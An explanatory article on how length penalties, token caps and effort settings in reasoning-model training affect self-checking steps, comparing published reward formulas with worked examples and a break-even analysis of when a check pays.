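# Length penalties and compute budgets in reasoning-model training, and what they do to self-checking

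## What is a verification step, and why do developers want shorter reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Much of the trace is checking. The model redoes a sum, tests a result against the conditions of the problem, or works through the whole problem again. Generating all this text takes time and money, so developers also train reasoning models to write less. They add a length penalty, which lowers the training score as the response gets longer, or set a token limit, which cuts off an attempt when it reaches the cap. Such length training could remove checks that catch mistakes as well as unnecessary ones.

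### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model writes one token at a time, and each depends on everything before it, so every later step can use a number the model has already written down.

Much of a reasoning model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A score that depends only on whether the final result is right is called an outcome reward.

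The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a recipe of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step its model R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 rollouts for each. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. An equally weighted score rewarded correct formatting, and nothing graded the reasoning itself. The training then compared each rollout with the other 15 on the same question:

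advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, despite the compute used to generate all 16 answers.

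The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so training reinforces a decisive correction and a needless repetition equally if they appear in the same right answer. A pure outcome reward also doesn't discourage length, since a right answer of 900 tokens receives the same reward as one of 9,000. During R1-Zero's training, its responses grew steadily longer, and its average score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Verification and reflection became common in its traces, although DeepSeek had not taught the model to verify its work. But ordinary language models already reflect occasionally, mostly to little effect, and reinforcement learning makes them do it far more often, according to earlier research cited by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Verification Dilemma*.

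### Rechecking a result and rethinking the approach

A verification step is any step whose purpose is to find out whether earlier work is right. Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5:

> I'll list them: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16... This will take a while. Alternatively, count the numbers that are divisible by 3 or 5 and subtract. Multiples of 3: 34. Multiples of 5: 20. Multiples of both: 6. Wait, let me recompute the first one. 3 × 34 = 102, which is over 100, so it is 33. Then 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, and 100 − 47 = 53. Let me double-check. Each run of 15 numbers contains 8 that qualify, so 1 to 90 gives 48. From 91 to 100: 91, 92, 94, 97, 98. That makes 53. The answer is 53.

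At the word "alternatively", the model changes strategy. It drops the list because listing is slow, and it has not tested anything. Long and colleagues call this a rethink, which means that the model revises its assumptions, abandons a plan or takes up another approach. They call recomputing the multiples of 3 a recheck, because it tests a result the model has already derived. It finds an error and leads to a correction, so it is a corrective check. The double-check at the end finds nothing wrong, so it is a confirmatory check. It is a recheck rather than a rethink, even though it uses a new method, because its purpose is to test the 53.

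Long and colleagues measured how often models do each by splitting four open models' traces on mathematics problems into steps and having GPT-5 label them. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks were 40 to 58% of these reflective steps, and GPT-5 labeled the great majority of the rechecks as confirmatory. All four models reflected most on the MATH500 problem set, which is easier than AIME, so reflection did not increase with difficulty.

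*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that two open reasoning models kept switching approach on hard mathematics problems and abandoned promising lines too early, a pattern it calls "underthinking". They switched more often in answers that turned out wrong. A model can therefore change strategies too readily while also rechecking sums that were never in doubt, and an instruction to be shorter does not by itself distinguish between the two habits.

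Every check in the invented trace is a self-check, because the model wrote it inside its own reasoning and relied only on its own arithmetic. An external check uses a tool: the model runs a program's tests, looks up a source or executes a calculation in code. The result comes from outside the model, so the check is less likely to pass a wrong answer. It also has different drawbacks, because the model has to wait for the tool and somebody has to pay for the call.

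### Where the charge of overthinking came from

The complaint that reasoning models think too much emerged in December 2024, when *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) compared reasoning models with conventional ones on the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens, or about twenty times as many. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 5 after 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving the answer thirteen times. It counted objects, subtracted to check the addition, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens, some of them to propose double-checking the answer on its fingers.

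The same pattern appeared in milder form on three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school sums to competition questions. When a model reached the right answer, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens in the response. The second often repeated the same method as a double-check. Repetition was more common on easy problems. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two lowest difficulty levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two highest.

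Chen and colleagues turned this into a measure called outcome efficiency. For a correctly answered question, it is the share of tokens written up to the first correct answer. For the sum above, it is 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. The measure is biased against checking because it counts any check after a correct answer as waste, even if the check was reasonable. Locating the first correct answer requires the answer key, which the model doesn't have.

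Chen and colleagues were somewhat cautious on this point in their own remedy. They trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses, shortened in several different ways. Training on examples that stopped at the first correct solution cut the model's average response on MATH500 from 2,408 tokens to 1,016 and lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 91.0%. When the examples kept one more correct solution, the average response was 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. The difference in accuracy is only nine problems in 500, but it was enough for them to adopt the version with the extra solution.

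Later writers have used "overthinking" more loosely. In *Stop Overthinking*, a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) apply it to excessively detailed or unnecessarily elaborate steps, including cases where the extra steps introduce errors. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts with an initial definition based only on the number of tokens, then looks for a structural one. The most useful definition covers only reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. The models in the 2+3 experiment are also old now. In its current developer guide, OpenAI describes its reasoning models as adaptive, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

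### What length costs

According to OpenAI, a single request uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the model GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1 and a 300-token recheck costs 1.5 cents. One such recheck per request adds $15,000 over a million requests. External checks also cost money. A web search costs one cent plus the price of the tokens it retrieves, and a container in which the model can run code costs at least three cents for a 20-minute session.

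Long reasoning is also slow, because the model generates tokens one at a time. In March 2025, Sui and colleagues asked two open models whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. QwQ-32B took 19 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 took 42, which is tolerable in a chat window but too slow for controlling a robot.

Developers also want shorter reasoning because it speeds up training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, called rollouts, and must generate new ones after every update. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time of a training step on one workload and 58% on a variant with longer chains of thought. Other measurements they cite range from 70% to over 90%. In the usual synchronous set-up, the update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished,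 so the longest ones determine how long it is delayed. *BatchGen* (2026) describes batches of 256 rollouts on 16 graphics processors. The last eight or fewer rollouts, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30 to 80% of the rollout time, while at least half the processors sat idle.

These delays add up. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of rollouts takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) reports that a whole run on a model of that size took 11 days on 128 processors to complete 385 steps, or about 41 minutes a step.

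Customers pay for every token, including those in small rechecks, so a developer who mainly wants cheaper answers has reason to shorten every response. Training speed depends mostly on the few longest rollouts, so a developer who mainly wants faster training has reason to cap those. Trimming a 300-token recheck from an average response does little to speed up training.

### Pressure in training and settings at use

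Length training changes a model's weights. If the model learns to stop recomputing its sums, it will skip this check on every later prompt, including hard ones, and the user may have no way to restore it.

A budget or effort setting applies to a single request and doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's models accept effort levels that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max". A customer can also cap the total output, but the model may reach the cap while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays and receives no visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic presents its own effort setting as a way to trade thoroughness against token use with a single model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the low level and thinks with no constraint on depth at the maximum. The setting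 also affects external checks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that effort controls how much Claude verifies, and that at higher levels Claude does more checking, such as running tests and double-checking.

Researchers can also intervene more selectively while a model is in use. Long and colleagues built a system that detects when a model is about to recheck something and inserts a sentence telling it to move on. Doing this at every recheck shortened traces by 11 to 13% on average and lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. Some of those mostly confirmatory checks had evidently helped the models reach correct answers. The intervention left the three models' weights unchanged, so switching it off restored the old behaviour, which would not happen if training had removed the habit of rechecking.

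Length penalties and compute budgets sometimes overlap, because a model may have to learn in training how to respond to a budget. In L1, a method that Sui and colleagues describe, developers add an instruction such as "Think for N tokens" to each training prompt and penalise the model for missing the target. The user then chooses the length, but training determines what the model leaves out when that length is short.

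It is hard to specify which checks a model should drop. In the trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the recomputation was corrective and the final double-check was confirmatory. Without the recomputation, the model would have arrived at 52, and the double-check would have given 53 and exposed the mistake. Without either check, the answer would have been 52. If the model had written 33 at the start, the same recomputation would have found nothing. The two checks begin with similar words, and nobody can tell which will matter before running them. A token count measures only their length. The question is whether a model drops the checks that would have found nothing or the ones that would have found the mistake when training penalizes only length.

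## How are length penalties and token limits built into the reward?

A length penalty needs a standard of comparison. Nine hundred tokens is far too many for 2 + 3 and very few for an olympiad problem, so a fixed penalty per token would most heavily penalize the questions that need the most work. Some researchers compare a rollout with the model's other attempts at the same question. Others write a target length into the prompt, or set a cap and score the output that fits within it. They also have to decide whether a wrong answer should lose reward for being long. The main experiments trained open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics questions, because a program can check the final answer.

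### Comparing attempts at the same question

Training of the kind DeepSeek used already samples several rollouts per question, and their lengths give a rough idea of how much writing the question takes. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct rollout with the other correct ones:

reward = 1 − α · σ(z) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

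z = (length of this rollout − mean length of the correct rollouts) ÷ standard deviation of their lengths

Here σ is the sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses α, the most reward a right answer can lose for its length, which must be at least 0 and less than 1. Wrong answers have no length term, so they earn 0 whether they take 500 tokens or 15,000. Since α is less than 1, even a very long right answer earns more than any wrong one.

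Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, in 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. The mean length is 3,500 tokens and the standard deviation is about 1,118, which gives z values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With α = 0.4, the rewards are about 0.917, 0.844, 0.756 and 0.683.

If the four answers had taken 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, the rewards would be the same. The reward depends only on relative length, so cutting 100 tokens from an easy answer can raise it as much as cutting 1,000 from a hard one. Arora and Zanette chose this to avoid penalizing long reasoning on hard problems more than short reasoning on easy ones. But the pressure to shorten answers never ends. Even after the model has learned to answer in 200 to 500 tokens, the 500-token answer still loses the most reward.

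The length term also changes which questions the model learns from. If the reward depended only on correctness, four right answers would all score the same, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the length term, the 2,000-token answer scores 0.156 above the average of the other three answers, and the 5,000-token answer scores 0.156 below the average of the other three. On questions the model always gets right, the update therefore depends only on length.

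Arora and Zanette left out DeepSeek's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards because it can cancel α. When every rollout is right, the rewards differ only because of the length term, and α scales those differences. Dividing by their standard deviation removes that scaling. In the example, the advantages become +1.32, +0.50, −0.50 and −1.32 whether α is 0.4 or 0.004, so even a tiny penalty acts at full strength on questions where every rollout is right. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, response length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

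Without the division, the method worked fairly well. Arora and Zanette applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, and ran only 100 training steps on 3,200 problems. With α = 0.1, the average response on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to about 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, responses used about half as many tokens at similar accuracy. The strongest setting, α = 0.4, reduced accuracy noticeably more. Arora and Zanette suspect that the responses shrank too fast for the model to adapt.

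The penalty accounts for only part of this saving. Responses also became shorter on MATH500 and AIME when α was 0, possibly because the model had never been trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing α = 0.2 with α = 0 better isolates the penalty's effect, which was to save 77% of the tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. The model still cut more on easier problems, even though the formula contains no measure of difficulty.

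Arora and Zanette also prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but only under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the model can assign any probability to any response, and that every question has at least one correct response. Such a model can learn a short correct response to each question, so it doesn't need to check for mistakes. A real model has to answer new questions, and its short responses to them may be wrong.

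Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025, places each rollout on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Moonshot adds a length term to the reward for correctness, ranging from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers receive the term only when it is negative, so the model loses reward for long wrong answers but gets no bonus for quick wrong guesses. Because the shortest and longest rollouts set the scale, one very long answer can leave little difference between the others. If four correct answers take 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 20,000 tokens, the first three get length terms of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.39.

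Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME, and its short-reasoning version scored 60.8. Moonshot had several methods for shortening reasoning, so the gap does not measure the effect of the length penalty alone. Sui and colleagues link the penalty to one of these methods, model merging, which combines the weights of separate models.

### The shortest right answer as the standard

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, assume that each question has an optimal reasoning length for a given model, below which the analysis is insufficient and above which it is redundant. Nobody can observe this length directly, so they estimate it from the shortest correct rollout in the group:

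reward = α · (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β · |length − length of the shortest correct rollout|

They set α to 1 or 2 and β to 0.001, so every 1,000 tokens of distance lowers the reward by one point. Wrong answers also lose reward for being either longer or shorter than the shortest right answer. If the whole group is wrong, the penalty uses the group's average length instead.

This reward can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. With α = 2 and a shortest correct rollout of 2,000 tokens, a correct 5,000-token answer gets −1 and a wrong 2,000-token answer gets 0. Arora and Zanette's formula prevents this.

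The shortest correct rollout is also a noisy estimate of the length a question needs. In a group of eight, one rollout may reach the right answer by a lucky guess or by skipping a step that usually matters, and its length then becomes the standard for the other seven.

Yi and colleagues showed that the choice of standard can determine whether training collapses. When they removed the correctness reward and always used the shortest rollout as the standard, whether right or wrong, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they kept the correctness reward and used the shortest rollout only for groups with no right answer. Under that standard, a model that fails a hard question eight times learns to fail it in fewer tokens, which is presumably how the damage starts. When they removed the correctness reward and kept the original standard, training continued, but accuracy fluctuated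 drastically.

With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 62% both on mathematics and on other tasks, including coding and general knowledge. Its accuracy rose by 7.1% on mathematics and fell by about 0.5% on the other tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's responses shrank by 78 to 79% on mathematics, and its accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3.2%, depending on α. On other tasks, its responses shrank by 75 to 77% and its accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.6%.

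The accuracy gains on mathematics are probably smaller than they look. Yi and colleagues sampled one response per problem, so the 7-billion-parameter model's rise on AIME from 36.7% to 53.3% corresponds to 11 and then 16 right answers out of 30. They also limited responses to 16,000 tokens in the evaluation. The same base model averaged about 14,000 tokens on AIME in Arora and Zanette's tests, which allowed 32,000, so many of its attempts must have run past 16,000 and would count as failures under the shorter limit. Some of the improvement may come from the model now finishing in time. The averages also hide some losses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 63.1% as responses shrank from 2,126 tokens to 535.

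Yi and colleagues divide advantages by the standard deviation, so β cancels whenever every rollout is right. Four right answers of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens get advantages between +1.34 and −1.34, and so do four right answers of 200 to 500 tokens. Their model's accuracy still held up in training, so the sharp drop that Arora and Zanette saw is not inevitable. This may be partly because Yi and colleagues changed its weights in smaller steps.

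### A target length in the prompt

The methods above give the user no say over length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in each training prompt, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The exact version of their reward is:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − α · |target − length|

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, whether the answer is right or wrong. A right answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens therefore scores below a wrong answer that hits the target exactly. This can happen only in extreme cases, because training capped responses at about 4,000 tokens.

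The exact version also penalises answers that are too short. If the target is 3,000 tokens and the model solves an easy question in 500, it loses 0.75 in reward. It could avoid that loss by writing 2,500 more tokens of almost anything, including checks of a result that was already certain. Depending on the target in the prompt, the exact version can therefore encourage unnecessary checking or discourage useful checking.

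For users who only want a ceiling, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with a maximum version:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × [α · (limit − length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1]

A right answer exactly at the token limit earns a reward of 0.5. With α at 0.0003, it earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 at 1,000 over. The reward changes gradually because a sudden drop to zero at the limit would give training little to learn from. Wrong answers earn 0 at every length, so the 0.5 keeps a right answer that is slightly too long above a wrong one. Below the limit, using fewer tokens still raises the reward until it reaches its maximum of 1, which with this α happens at 1,667 tokens under.

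The user picks the length, so these models have no single figure for tokens saved. Aggarwal and Welleck compared them with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained under a 4,000-token cap without a length target. The exact version scored about 1% lower than this capped model, mostly because of AIME, and the maximum version matched the capped model. The maximum version often used far fewer tokens than the exact one, sometimes half as many. The capped model is a lenient baseline, because the original model had trained with up to 24,000 tokens and did better. Aggarwal and Welleck expected that training with longer responses would close that gap, but they lacked the compute to try it.

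Average lengths came within about 3% of the request on mathematics, but were off by 20 to 40% on other subjects. With small budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model scored 20 to 25 percentage points above s1, a method that stops the model at the limit without changing its weights. s1 often interrupts a long solution, whereas a model trained to expect a limit can plan a short one.

### Hard caps

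Every training run has some maximum response length, because memory and time are finite. Developers can turn this maximum into a length penalty by lowering it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, kept DeepSeek's outcome reward and changed only the text it applies to:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a right final answer, otherwise 0

The model's instructions also included the token limit. There is no length penalty for wrong answers or for correct answers that fit within the limit, so under a 4,000-token cap, correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens earn the same reward. A response that exceeds the cap earns no reward. A rollout that reaches the right result at token 3,500 but is still double-checking it at token 4,000 therefore scores the same as a wrong answer.

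Hou and colleagues lowered the token cap in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000, because nearly every rollout would fail under a very tight cap at the start, leaving the model with nothing to learn from. After each stage, they accepted a drop of up to a tenth in accuracy on older AIME problems in exchange for shorter responses, and kept the saved version of the model with the shortest responses within that limit.

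The three models responded differently. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Only the first model avoided a loss, and it was also the only one that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR is the same model after different reinforcement learning that allowed much longer responses, and it started at 65.7%. The first model's accuracy may well have stayed stable because gains from the extra training offset losses from the cap.

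Lowering the cap gradually helped DeepScaleR, which scored 63.2% this way and 61.7% when Hou and colleagues set it directly to 2,000 tokens. It did not help QwQ-32B, which scored 82.4% with the gradual schedule and 82.7% with the direct one.

The models still exceeded the cap after training. In the final tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens, QwQ-32B averaged 7,631 tokens on AIME after training down to a cap of 2,000. Hou and colleagues conclude that the training had not hurt deep thinking on hard problems. But QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.5% on AIME and only from 95.1% to 93.8% on MATH500, so the model lost more on problems that called for long reasoning.

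### What to do with a rollout that runs out of room

With a token cap, the developer must decide how to score an unfinished rollout. Scoring it as zero treats it as a wrong answer. If 5 of the 12 wrong rollouts in the earlier group of 16 were marked wrong only because they ran out of tokens, they would get the same advantage of −0.58 as the other 7, and the update would make everything in them less likely, including sound steps and any checks. Checks tend to come late in a trace, so a cap often cuts them off.

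The alternative is to leave unfinished rollouts out of the update. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this overlong filtering. The argument for it is that penalising sound reasoning just for its length gives the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. In the paper's tests, adding the filtering to a basic version of DeepSeek's method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

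Filtering removes the penalty for running past the cap, so it also removes the incentive to stay under it. The team therefore added a graded penalty near the cap. In its training runs, the length term was:

- 0 for responses of up to 16,384 tokens
- a value that falls in a straight line from 0 to −1 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

The recipe adds this term to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer and a wrong answer of the same length lose the same amount. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A wrong answer always scores lower than a right one, whatever their lengths. A self-check that keeps the response below 16,384 tokens incurs no penalty, so this term is much gentler than a penalty that applies at every length.

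One unrelated change raised the score from 36% to 38%, and adding this penalty raised it to 41%, so the penalty accounts for about three points. The full recipe reached 50%. The DAPO team wanted steadier training and higher scores, and its headline result is a score rather than a token saving.

These gains do not carry over to every setting. *VL Norm* (2025) applied the rest of the DAPO recipe to a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found neither technique effective. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because overlong ones were no longer penalized. The graded penalty produced the shortest, and the paper reports that it limited both exploration and performance. CountDown is a much narrower task than competition mathematics and the model was about a tenth of the size, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the effect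 of a graded penalty depends on how many tokens the task needs relative to the cap.

Length can also affect training through the way the program averages its updates, even when it isn't part of the reward. DeepSeek's method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), averages over the tokens within each rollout before it averages across rollouts. Each token in a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a failed rollout of 1,000. As a result, according to *DAPO*, GRPO did too little to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long rollouts, and responses grew unhealthily long. The DAPO recipe instead weights every token in the group equally. If responses lengthen during training, the cause may be this averaging rather than the model learning to reason more carefully.

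### The same four answers under each rule

The table applies each rule to the four right answers from the first example. The values for Aggarwal and Welleck are for a requested length of 3,000 tokens, with the same α in both versions. The value for Hou and colleagues is for their 4,000-token cap. For Kimi k1.5, the table gives only the length term, which is added to the reward for correctness.

| Rule | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Does a wrong answer lose reward for length? |
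|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.756 | 0.683 | No |
| Kimi k1.5, length term | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 | Yes, if it is above the midpoint of the group's range |
| Yi and colleagues, α = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Yes, for any distance from the shortest right answer |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes, for missing the target |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, maximum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
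| Hou and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| *DAPO* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, above 16,384 tokens |

The term "length penalties" covers rules that affect checking quite differently. Suppose the 3,000-token answer is the 2,000-token answer plus a long confirmatory check. The check lowers the reward under four of the seven rules, doesn't change it under the two hard caps, and raises it under the exact target.

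Researchers disagree most about how to treat the length of wrong answers. Penalising a long wrong answer discourages rambling, and Yi and colleagues note that wrong traces are often the longer ones. But a model that is wrong may have needed another check, and the penalty pushes it to stop sooner. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method called AutoThink that takes the opposite approach to Kimi k1.5 on wrong answers. AutoThink's reward falls with length when the answer is right and rises with length when the answer is wrong. The model can respond to this reward only if something in the question or in its own reasoning signals, while it is still writing, that it may be wrong.

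Other designs in the same survey make the penalty depend on the model's accuracy. One adjusts the strength of the penalty during training as accuracy changes. Another gives a length reward only on problems where every rollout is right, and the reward is larger when a response leaves more of its token allowance unused. This is more cautious than penalizing length on every right answer, because on a problem the model sometimes gets wrong, the right rollouts may be right because they included a check.

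### What developers disclose about their own models

Most of these formulas come from academic groups that retrained models other people had released. Developers say less about their own products. In March 2025, the DAPO team complained that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key technical details, which made the results hard to reproduce. Customers who select a "low" effort setting also can't tell which reward taught the model to respond to it.

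The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the phone maker vivo added a length penalty to the reward to curb overthinking in a model with 3 billion parameters. The penalty applies only to right answers, and wrong answers get a length reward of zero. Vivo adjusted the penalty's strength during training, because a penalty that faded too quickly could make the later stages unstable. The company reports that the penalty significantly reduced average response length. A separate penalty targets repetition directly by multiplying the reward for the answer whenever a response contains repetitive patterns.

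According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver first trained its model to reason well and then added Aggarwal and Welleck's two rewards. It used the exact version for about 300 steps to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning, and then the maximum version for about 100 steps to make that reasoning as short as possible. The prompts asked the model to think for at most 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The largest of these budgets is four times the longest target in the original experiments, which leaves the model far more room to check its work on hard questions.

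## When does skipping a check earn more reward than making it?

A check can change whether the final answer is right, and it always makes the response longer. Suppose a model has a draft answer and can either submit it or check it first. What checking does to accuracy depends on three probabilities:

- p, the chance that the draft is wrong
- d, the chance that the check repairs a wrong draft
- f, the chance that the check spoils a right one

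Without the check, accuracy is 1 − p. With it:

accuracy after checking = (1 − p) + pd − (1 − p)f

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same identity to audit any step that revises an answer. In one test, the open model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama corrected a larger share of answers than it spoiled, but it had about five times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

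A check can therefore do harm even when its length isn't penalized. It raises accuracy only if d is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times f. Reitich points out that this multiple is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

The repair rate d is the chance that the model notices an error times the chance that it then fixes it, and f is the chance that it flags a right answer times the chance that it then makes that answer wrong. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a checker flagged 82% of wrong claims about molecular formulas and the model repaired 97% of those, so d was about 0.80 and the error rate fell from 22% to about 4%. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working at a computer terminal detected 61% of their errors on average and repaired 49% of the ones they detected, so d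 was roughly 0.3.

The spoiling rate, the share of right answers that a check turns wrong, is rarely zero. In published results that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 primary-school problems right at first but only 183 after it was asked to review its answers, so it must have spoiled at least 8 of the 191, or about 4%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that every self-verification strategy it compared broke more answers than it fixed over repeated rounds. Both results come from separate rounds of revision, and a recheck inside a reasoning trace may spoil fewer answers.

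### The break-even condition

Under Arora and Zanette's reward, a wrong answer earns nothing and a right one earns a length factor between 1 − α and 1. The expected reward is therefore accuracy multiplied by the length factor. The check pays when

[(1 − p) + pd − (1 − p)f] × factor with the check > (1 − p) × factor without it

Let R be the factor without the check divided by the factor with it. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the factor with the check, then rearranging, gives:

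p ÷ (1 − p) > (R − 1 + f) ÷ d

The left side is the odds that the draft is wrong. The right side rises with the penalty for the extra length and with the spoiling rate, and falls as the check gets better at repairing errors.

The 4,000-token rollout in the earlier example could be the 3,000-token one plus a 1,000-token check. With α = 0.4, the shorter rollout's factor is 0.844 and the longer one's is 0.756, so R is about 1.116, and checking has to multiply accuracy by that much to earn the same reward as skipping. A perfect check (d = 1, f = 0) raises accuracy from 1 − p to 1, which is enough only if p is above 10.4%. If the draft is wrong 5% of the time, checking it perfectly earns 0.756 on average. Submitting it unchecked earns 0.95 × 0.844 = 0.802, even though accuracy is five percentage points lower.

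The model samples some rollouts with the check and some without, and training raises the probability of whichever kind earns the higher average reward, without the model calculating which kind that is.

The table gives the value of p above which the same 1,000-token check pays, for different penalties and different kinds of check.

| Penalty strength | Perfect check | Repairs 50%, spoils none | Repairs 50%, spoils 4% | Repairs 30%, spoils 4% |
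|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | 11.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| α = 0.2 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 23.1% |
| α = 0.4 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 34.3% |

Without a length penalty, a check that never spoils a correct answer always earns more reward than skipping it. At α = 0.1, the quality of the check affects the threshold for checking more than the penalty does. Replacing a perfect check with one that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of correct ones raises the threshold by 15 points, while adding the penalty raises it by 2 to 6 points.

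The threshold also depends on how long the check is compared with the spread of lengths in the group. In the same group, a 300-token recheck would lengthen the 3,000-token answer to 3,300, and a perfect recheck would earn more reward than skipping it once p exceeded about 3%. On an easier question, where the right answers took 200 to 500 tokens, the same recheck would lengthen a 300-token answer to 600, 100 tokens more than the longest of the others, and the threshold would be about 24%. Measuring length relative to the group therefore penalizes a check of a given length much more on easy questions.

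All these figures assume a fixed group mean and standard deviation, as if only one rollout changed. If every rollout dropped its 1,000-token check, the mean would also fall by 1,000 and the length factors would not change, so the model would lose accuracy without gaining any length reward. But the update scores each rollout against the others in its group, so one that skips the check still earns more reward than those that make it.

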